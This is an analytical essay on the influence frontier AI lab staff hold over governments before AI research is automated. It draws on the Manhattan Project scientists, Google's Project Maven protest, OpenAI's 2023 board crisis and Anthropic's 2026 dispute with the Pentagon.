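# Frontier AI lab staff and geopolitics: their influence before AI research is automated, and what would end it

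## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

A few thousand researchers and engineers at a handful of companies build the world's most capable AI systems. Governments want those systems for defense, intelligence work and economic growth, and currently cannot get them without these staff. Some observers conclude that the staff have unusual influence over what states do with AI. They also expect this influence to be temporary, because AI systems are increasingly taking over AI development, and states will not have to listen to the staff once AI can replace them. Staff who want to affect how states use AI would therefore have to do so before they are replaced.

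Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, and some lists add Elon Musk's xAI. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, an engineer who spent a few years on the technical side of such a lab, wrote of a "shrinking leverage window", meaning the period in which a refusal by staff would still deprive a government or a company of something it cares about.

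The argument mostly concerns the United States. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that China's Communist Party sets long-term strategy and steers private firms toward it. Chinese researchers may be just as hard to replace, but they would be dealing with a very different kind of state if they refused to cooperate.

### Who lab staff are

"Lab staff" here means the researchers and engineers who build the models. The term excludes the executives, board members and owners who direct the company, even those who began as researchers.

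Company headcounts give an upper limit on their number. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times. The newspaper learned of the plan from two unnamed people. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball put the workforce of each major American lab in the "single-digit thousands".

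Those totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. The group whose departure would set a lab back is much smaller, and estimates of its size are loose. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one that depends on 15 executives, and also imagines a "last 50 people in the building" whose judgment no machine can copy. These numbers are only illustrative. Hundreds per lab seems a reasonable working guess.

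*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of lab researchers, officials and forecasters, divides research work at AI labs between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas should get scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs to keep them from crashing, look for bugs and efficiency gains, and build datasets. In practice, the two jobs overlap a good deal.

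Both kinds of work involve several specialties. Architecture is the design of the neural network. Training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, partly from examples and partly by trial and error. Other specialists prepare the data or evaluate what a finished model can do. Alignment researchers try to make the model behave as its developers intend. Even a very good specialist in one of these fields cannot easily switch to another, which is partly why losing a few people can hurt.

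Pay is some evidence of scarcity. Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that staff cost Anthropic more than $100,000 per person per month. But this cost partly reflects investors' hopes for the company, since figures that EconoTimes took from Anthropic's filing imply that stock made up at least $1.9 billion of its $3.15 billion in personnel expenses in the first half of 2026. It is also an average across all staff, not only the scarce specialists.

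### Why governments want what the labs make

For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures. They sorted the stakes into three categories: the use and deterrence of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's understanding of its rivals. They work for OpenAI, so they have an interest in AI being important, but events in 2026 support a good part of the case.

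Cyber operations are the clearest example. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an effort to find flaws in the world's most important software. An attacker can exploit the same flaw that a defender wants to patch, so a state has reason to want this capability for attack or defense.

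Segal notes that the US military was using Claude to support its operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The longer-term military interest is in planning. Pruet and colleagues describe a "planning horizon", the number of sequential decisions ahead at which a planner can still judge consequences reliably. Some moves, such as rerouting supplies, can look good for several steps and turn bad only later. If the harm takes eight steps to appear, a side that can see ten steps ahead can lure an opponent that can see only six into making the move. A modest improvement in a model could therefore matter a lot if it carries one side past that depth, but otherwise hardly at all.

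The case for intelligence analysis is more general. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a model could work out a secret from unprotected facts. Their precedent is public-key cryptography, which British intelligence discovered and kept secret for years before others discovered it independently. Anne Neuberger, one of their interviewees, warned that enemies could locate American forces from patterns in how those forces operate.

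As for economic strength, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 1,300% more than a year earlier. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that half of the Fortune 500 were paying it $100,000 a year. These figures show how many large firms a government would affect if it disrupted a lab, though one company's sales are a poor measure of national growth.

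### Why governments buy it

By Segal's figures, the US government spent roughly $3.3 billion on nondefense AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, more than thirty times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the public figure leaves out defense and the private one includes money for running commercial products. But Anthropic alone spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, well over twice that annual federal figure, and Fried reports computing commitments of $637 billion for the years ahead.

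Cost does not seem to explain, at least not fully, why the US government buys frontier AI instead of building it. The Pentagon expected to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025, according to Pruet and colleagues. Anthropic's computing and personnel costs in early 2026 were running at about $24 billion a year, roughly a sixth of that. A determined US government could find that much money, though the commitments for later years would be harder to match. Most other countries could not find $24 billion a year.

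Money does not reliably buy a team that works well together. Meta hired researchers away from OpenAI and DeepMind with pay packages in the dozens of millions of dollars but, by jhallard's account, still had not regained a place beside the leading American labs. Much of a successful team's know-how is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down. Seizing a lab's documents and chips would not give a government the researchers' sense of why a training run is going wrong.

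Segal calls the labs "indispensable partners for states", which is a claim about companies. To extend it to their employees, the argument needs the further premise that the labs cannot do without particular people. Automation could make that premise false even if states still needed the labs just as much.

### From coding help to a closed loop

Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up the research and engineering behind better AI. The term therefore covers an engineer with a coding assistant as well as a lab with no human researchers at all. Their ladder of research tasks, together with the stages in Anthropic's account of its own work, gives a rough scale:

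1. Coding help: a chatbot drafts a few lines, and an engineer copies them into a program.
2. Coding agents: the system writes and runs whole programs, and works for hours without a person stepping in.
3. Experiments: a person specifies the question, and the system implements the test, gathers the data and analyzes the result.
4. Ideas: the system proposes the experiments and draws lessons from them.
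5. Strategy: the system chooses research directions and decides how to divide the computing budget.
6. Closed loop: the system designs and trains its own successor, and the successor does the same.

The last of these is recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Anthropic defined it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and said that this had not yet happened and was not inevitable. The company is nonetheless working toward it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read "closing the loop" as the core of the business plan Anthropic presented to investors.

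Labs move up this scale unevenly. A system can be excellent at making code run faster but mediocre at deciding which problem is worth a month of computing. The ability to judge which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing is called research taste, and people who work on automation often name it as the last research skill that machines will acquire. The amount of work machines do also does not show how much a lab still needs its people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every employee hour, and that human attention had become the bottleneck.

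Staff could lose their influence before AI research is fully automated. If machines ran every experiment and humans supplied only research taste, a state would need the cooperation of perhaps a few dozen people. Those people might be in a very strong position, but they might also be much easier to persuade, pay or replace than a workforce of thousands.

### Leverage and unilateral state action

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decision because that party would lose something by going ahead without you. The more that party would lose, the more leverage you have. If an engineer's resignation would delay a project by a week, the engineer's leverage over an official depends on how much that delay matters to the official, and the engineer has none if the official doesn't mind waiting.

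How much leverage lab staff have depends on how easily each side could manage without the other. The staff are unusually well placed to leave. California does not enforce contract clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a surprising share of core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and can afford to quit, jhallard writes. But a meaningful share of lab employees are in the US on work visas, which gives the government some leverage over them.

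Unilateral state action here means a government directing or running frontier AI development without the consent of the people who now do the work. Buying access to a model under a contract does not count. Neither does seizing a finished model and stopping there, because the government would have that model but not the ability to make the next one. jhallard expects a seized model to fall behind the frontier within about three months.

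Nationalization, in which a government takes ownership or effective control of a company, overlaps with unilateral action but is not the same thing. It can happen gradually, through loan guarantees and board seats. A government could nationalize a lab with its researchers' consent if they were glad to stay. It could also act without their consent through a private lab that carried out its orders over their objections, but this would succeed only if the objections did not slow the lab down.

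### Three kinds of influence

Discussions of staff power often run together three different things: withholding work, speaking with authority, and shaping the product.

Withholding work is leverage in the strict sense. Researchers can resign, strike or refuse to join a project. They can also comply but put in less effort, since no law can make them try their hardest. In a hypothetical scenario by jhallard, the government compels a lab to retrain a model without its restrictions. The lab complies, but staff stop working late and write memos to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long as usual.

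Speaking with authority works by persuasion, so it can influence listeners who do not need the speaker's labor. Pruet and colleagues compare the information that governments need from AI labs with the technical advice that nuclear scientists gave on deterrence and non-proliferation during the Cold War. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, illustrated the demand for such advice when he told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. A scientist who has left the field can still testify before a legislature, so this influence could outlast the need for the scientist's work. Toner and colleagues expect heavily automated research to produce fewer results that people can follow and leave less time to review them. If so, staff would gradually lose their knowledge advantage over outsiders, and their influence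 might fade.

Shaping the product means affecting what a model will and will not do. In the same invented scenario, the government obtains a model under a contract with no restrictions, then discovers that the model refuses tasks that look like part of an automated "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The refusals are trained into the weights, so they remain even if the people who trained the model resign. But they last only until someone retrains the model, and in an ordinary company management decides whether to include them.

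One person can do all three in the same month, which is probably why they are easy to confuse. Researchers who sign a public letter offer their expert judgment, and may also hint that they will quit. If a government then changes its policy, it matters whether it was responding to the judgment or the threat, because automation would make the threat ineffective long before it made the judgment worthless.

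### From employer to state

Staff usually act through their employer, which then deals with the state, so even a clear success with management may not change government policy.

Anthropic's employees have few formal rights. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, an entity that belongs to the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The employees' special class of shares carries votes only on "certain limited matters". Those votes are still important because, on Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees acting together can overrule the independent trust that elects most of the board. But the employees cannot do that alone, and any influence they have over daily decisions comes from the company's need to keep them.

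If staff use their influence to get their lab to turn down a military contract, the government can take the contract to a competitor. According to jhallard, the leading labs overtake one another on public rankings within weeks, so the substitute may be nearly as good. The government can also put pressure on the lab's executives, or give money and computing power to a weaker lab that is willing to cooperate. The refusal changes what the state does only if the company holds out and its competitors are unwilling or unable to replace it. That would ordinarily require staff at several labs to refuse the same thing at about the same time.

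## Earlier cases, 1945 to 2024: atomic scientists, Project Maven and OpenAI's board crisis

Technical staff pressed governments and employers over the use of their work long before 2026, with mixed results. Three cases resemble the present one: the scientists who built the first atomic bombs, the Google employees who opposed a Pentagon contract in 2018, and the OpenAI employees who threatened to quit in November 2023. The same questions apply to each: whether the government or employer still needed the staff, whether it could replace them, whether the staff shared one demand, and what changed.

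### The attempt to limit the bomb's use

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime program to build an atomic bomb. By 1945 its Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of its work, while Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs, was busier than ever. The Chicago scientists had time to worry about what the Army would do with the bomb.

Seven of them formed a committee under the physicist James Franck, who took its secret report to Washington that June. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before any use against Japan. The committee worried mainly about the arms race it expected to follow. It argued that other countries already knew the basic physics, so secrecy would protect the United States for a few years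 at most, and that a larger stockpile would not stop a surprise attack. The remaining option was an international agreement, which required trust, and the committee doubted that anyone would trust a country that had just used such a weapon without warning. It guessed that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

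The report annoyed project officials enough that they inked out a full sentence. It also came too late, because the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, had decided on June 1 in favor of using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). The committee's scientific panel, made up of J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" and added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

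Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had helped start the bomb project in 1939, then tried to reach Truman by petition. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he first asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. That version got 59 signatures, and Szilard softened it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated July 17, the day after the first bomb test. In it, Szilard and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they wanted Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

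Many of the signers were people the Army could spare. Of the 70, 20 were junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants, and about a dozen worked in biology or health, though Eugene Wigner, a leading physicist, and a few senior managers also signed. All 70 belonged to the Chicago laboratory. Drafts of the petition also circulated at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, until military authorities objected that it implied a usable weapon existed. Nobody circulated it at Los Alamos, where a refusal to work might have delayed the bombs. Edward Teller had meant to collect signatures there, but Oppenheimer talked him out of it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

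Truman never saw the petition. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project. Groves kept it until August, when an assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as secret. But Ord (2022), in a study of the bomb's lessons for new technologies, writes that it went through James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who opposed it. Ord may have merged two episodes, since Byrnes had refused to pass on an earlier memo from Szilard that spring.

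What happened to the signers is less clear. Ord writes that Groves fired many of them. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, used two lists in the National Archives on which someone had marked each signer "Important" or "Not Important" and noted many termination dates. Dannen infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but the lists probably date from late 1945 and late 1946, when scientists were leaving the project in large numbers, so a termination date does not prove a firing. The Nuclear Museum says that few signers continued in weapons work, because many could not get security clearance and others did not want to do such work. Groves also looked for evidence of wrongdoing by Szilard and found none.

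The Chicago scientists did not fully agree on what to ask for. In a July poll of 150 of them, Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted:

- 23 for using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective
- 69 for a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use
- 39 for a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender
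- 16 for a public demonstration and no military use
- 3 for keeping the weapon secret and not using it in the war

So 124 of the 150 wanted some kind of demonstration, but only 19 wanted to rule out military use. The most popular option, a "military demonstration" in Japan, was vague enough that it could have meant dropping the bomb on a naval base.

### Whether their influence ended when the bomb worked

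The scientists may have lost their influence over the bomb's use once it worked. By July 17, 1945, the Army had a tested design and nearly everything it needed for the August attacks, so a strike by scientists in Chicago probably would not have delayed them.

But the atomic scientists had little say over policy even when the Army needed them most. Ord recounts that Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a high-level political committee, and that Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told the scientists not to consider or suggest policy. In 1944 Niels Bohr won Roosevelt's sympathy for a proposal to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, but Churchill rejected the idea and it was not adopted.

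Hardly any of the atomic scientists tried withholding their work. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb program, and the project went on without him. Until the spring of 1945, most of his colleagues feared a German bomb and would have seen a refusal to work as helping Hitler. The successful test ended the scientists' chance to hold back the first bombs, but almost none of them had tried to do so.

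The Army also still needed scientists after the war, but many left Los Alamos for universities and industry. The laboratory "very nearly perished", according to *Los Alamos*, a history of its early years. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, the Army concluded that the laboratory had temporarily lost the ability to keep the more complex implosion bomb ready for use. As a stopgap, the Army authorized more bombs of the Hiroshima type, which wasted scarce uranium-235. Most of these scientists left because the war was over and they had better offers, but their departure weakened the arsenal more than any petition had.

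### Civilian control of atomic energy, 1945 to 1946

In September 1945 Samuel Allison, speaking for 17 atomic scientists, said they would not work on any study whose results they could not share. If strict censorship continued, they would study the colors of butterflies instead, according to the Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Force* (1945). The scientists were now threatening, at least half seriously, to withhold their work.

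Their immediate target was the May-Johnson bill, the War Department's plan for governing atomic energy after the war. It allowed the president to put military officers in the top jobs in some circumstances. Anyone who shared atomic information without permission would face a fine of up to $100,000 or five years in prison, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman urged Congress to pass the bill on October 3. The House committee planned a single day of hearings, with witnesses close to the War Department.

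The scientists again disagreed. The Nuclear Museum says that the vast majority opposed the bill, but *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the program, records that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found it acceptable. The opponents did share a simple demand, to stop the bill, and they could now argue in public. They lobbied members of Congress, formed associations, and gained the support of groups such as the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations. Some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, according to TIME's *The Atomic Age*.

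The committee added a second day of hearings, at which Szilard testified, and Truman withdrew his support for the bill. A Senate committee advised by the physicist Edward Condon then worked on a replacement, which Senator Brien McMahon sponsored. Truman signed it on August 1, 1946. Five civilian commissioners took over the production of fissionable material and the custody of atomic weapons. *The Manhattan Project* notes that Groves had objected to civilian custody of the weapons.

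The scientists did not get everything they wanted. The military got a liaison committee, and the president could still order the commission to hand over weapons. The Act created a new class of secret "restricted data" and ended wartime nuclear cooperation with Britain, so the National WWII Museum seems generous when it also credits the scientists with loosening the restrictions on sharing knowledge.

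It is hard to say how much of the change the scientists caused. In *Our History*, the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the project founded in November 1945, calls itself "instrumental" in passing the Act. But several legislators also opposed the bill, according to Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge. Still, the House had been moving the bill along quickly until the scientists objected, so they probably made a real difference.

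Publicity seems to explain most of the contrast with July. Hiroshima had made the bomb public and its builders famous, so they could bypass the Army and appeal to Congress and voters. Allison's threat may have helped, but their influence came mostly from their authority, which did not depend on the Army needing their labor. That authority had limits. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of the commission's scientific advisory committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. The commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance four years later.

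### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage using AI. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general whom Pruet and colleagues later interviewed, ran it. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive to pull out of the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. On June 1 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

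Google gave up little immediate revenue by giving way. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, although executives hoped it would lead to much larger ones. The 4,000 signers made up roughly 5% of the workforce, and Google was competing hard for AI researchers, who could easily find other jobs. The possibility that some signers might quit and promising recruits might go elsewhere was enough to give managers a reason to yield.

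The Pentagon lost much less than the employees had hoped, and they hardly changed its policy. By 2018 many companies could build software to recognize objects in images, and other contractors carried on with Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company that sought defense business, took up the work, and in 2024 the Army awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons, which the employees had won less than seven years earlier.

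Google employees who protested in 2024 achieved less. That April, some held sit-ins at offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people, some of whom said they had not taken part, and kept the contract.

Companies had by then learned to deal with staff protests, according to Abdalla (2025) in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*. They retaliated more, and they signed contracts with clauses that prevent cancellation under pressure from workers, so a manager who wants to placate the staff has to breach the contract. The small number of protesters mattered too. Abdalla points out that a company can easily replace two people but would struggle to replace 2,000, and for a company of Google's size, 50 is much closer to two.

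### How often tech workers act

Abdalla also counted worker actions at Google and Microsoft, starting with a search of ProQuest's archive of American newspapers for articles about the two companies' employees, up to March 22, 2025. The search returned 11,859 articles, of which 1,201 looked relevant from their titles and 154 remained after a full reading. These described 153 separate actions over about four decades, which peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Google's workers acted more often than Microsoft's.

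Most of these actions did not concern governments. Working conditions, including pay and benefits, accounted for 43 of them, while war and Palestine together accounted for 22, or 14%. The most common methods were anonymous leaks and mild internal protests such as petitions, with 33 cases each, followed by lawsuits, with 25.

The decline since the late 2010s may partly reflect changes in newspaper coverage, as Abdalla acknowledges that editors may have lost interest. Only about 40% of the actions overlapped with those in Collective Action in Tech, a separate database, although the two sources show a similar pattern over time. A simple count also gives a petition with 4,000 names the same weight as one person's lawsuit. Google and Microsoft are far larger than OpenAI or Anthropic, so their staff may behave differently. Abdalla openly sides with the activists and wants them to be more radical,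 but the method is simple enough for someone less sympathetic to repeat.

In a separate exercise, Abdalla asked activists who worked at the two companies, or had recently left, to compare 37 kinds of action. They considered quitting one of the riskiest but ranked it in the lower half for impact. Among protests, they rated strikes and workplace disruption highest for both risk and impact. Only five people completed the whole exercise, so the evidence is thin, but it fits Maven, where the dozen resignations probably mattered less than the 4,000 signatures. A threat by nearly all staff to quit together is very different from a few individual resignations.

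### OpenAI, November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. On Monday most of the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate Altman and resign, and warning that the signers might otherwise leave for Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

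Microsoft's job offer made the threat believable. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Early on Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. The staff letter cited Microsoft's assurance that it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI.

Mass resignations usually never start, because whoever goes first gives up a salary and achieves little. OpenAI employees, however, could expect to move to Microsoft with their colleagues and continue much the same research, still on Microsoft's chips. Microsoft also held rights to OpenAI's existing technology, so the new group would not have had to start from nothing.

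We can't know how many would really have gone. Some employees later told Business Insider that they had not wanted to work for Microsoft. But the board had to guess, and if it wrongly guessed that they would stay, it would be in charge of a nearly empty company.

The staff also wanted the same outcome as their managers and investors. Many of them had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. So the episode is weak evidence that employees could force a policy on executives who opposed it. It also doesn't suggest that staff will always use their influence for caution, since the directors they drove out had been responsible for holding the company to its public mission.

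A government would have been a much harder opponent for the staff than OpenAI's board, which had no other researchers to use and no way to punish people who left. A government may have both, and it can also pressure whoever offers those people jobs. Microsoft could offer to hire the whole staff because no government opposed it, and it might have hesitated if the dispute had been with the Pentagon, one of its large customers.

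### Who has to find the replacement

How hard staff are to replace depends on who has to replace them. Google could not easily have replaced 4,000 employees, but the Pentagon only had to find another contractor for Project Maven. In July 1945 the Army could use the bombs it had almost finished without replacing anyone in Chicago, but a few months later it could not find enough experienced people to keep its implosion bombs ready.

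Staff at frontier labs are in one respect better placed than the Chicago scientists were, because a government that wants to stay at the frontier will keep needing them. A bomb built in 1945 could still have destroyed a city years later, but jhallard estimates that a seized AI model would soon be outdated. However, much of what armies want from AI may be closer to software that finds trucks in drone footage, and a government that needs only that would not keep needing the staff.

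In another respect the atomic scientists were better placed than AI lab staff. A government that meets a refusal at one AI lab can turn to another, which is why the 2026 letter from employees of several labs is of interest. During the war the American government had no rival bomb program to turn to, and for about three years a collective refusal by the Manhattan Project's scientists could have stopped the work. Most of them wanted the bomb built, so they never tried it.

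## February to June 2026: the US government's two confrontations with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its last restrictions on military use of Claude, and tried to cut the company off from government and defense business when it refused. The dispute led hundreds of employees at competing labs to speak out publicly. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company shut them off for everyone. This second dispute left some of Anthropic's own staff without access to the models.

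### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Department of War, which was called the Department of Defense until the Trump administration renamed it in September 2025, already relied on Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Both facts are undisputed in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's later ruling on the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. When the dispute came to a head, Claude was the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*, which cites Bloomberg.

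Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that kill without a human making the decision. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

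In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From early December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research. On January 9 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

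Anthropic had different reasons for each refusal. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that using current models this way would endanger American troops and civilians. Better models could remove that objection, but not the one to surveillance, which concerned rights and gaps in the law. Amodei told Michael that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

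Amodei gave staff an example in a leaked internal memo. According to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, Amodei explained that the Pentagon may legally buy personal data, including people's locations, from commercial vendors. AI could then turn that data into profiles of citizens' movements and loyalties. He also wrote that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". If so, the Pentagon cared a good deal about this use. But the memo gives only one side's account, and Amodei later apologized for its tone and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

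### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold "any veto power" over it. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Hegseth warned that the government might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

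Congress passed that law in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to accept government orders needed for national defense and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. The law also lets the government collect information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.

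It is less clear that the Act lets a president rewrite a supplier's terms, or make its engineers build something it doesn't sell. In Anthropic's case, the power to rewrite terms might have been enough for a while. The two limits were contractual, so an order overriding the contract could have opened existing models to the forbidden uses with little work from Anthropic's staff, except where training made the models refuse. But building a better model the following year would still have required willing researchers.

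The two threats were also hard to reconcile. As Lin pointed out, using the Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that the company endangered it.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the requested access. He had already offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch from Claude if it preferred another vendor.

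### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and went further, writing that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", as *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026) recounts. Amazon and Google both sell to the military and supply Anthropic with computing power, so a ban that broad could have crippled the company.

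The formal designation was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the Pentagon's March 4 letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied such a designation to an American company.

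### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). By December, Anthropic had won in one court and lost in the other.

In San Francisco, Lin blocked the government's measures in late March and ruled against them permanently on August 27. The government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum, written after two of them. The government had also dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the military installed it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by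 retaliating against Anthropic and the Fifth by denying it due process, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On April 8 it declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case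 Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The designation that the appeals court upheld still kept Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, and the two sides had announced no settlement. Relations had nonetheless improved. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signaled a thaw in early September, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour,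 Says US Commerce Chief* (2026).

### The "We Will Not Be Divided" letter

Before the ultimatum expired, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It called on the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The two uses it wanted them to refuse, "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight", closely matched Anthropic's two exceptions.

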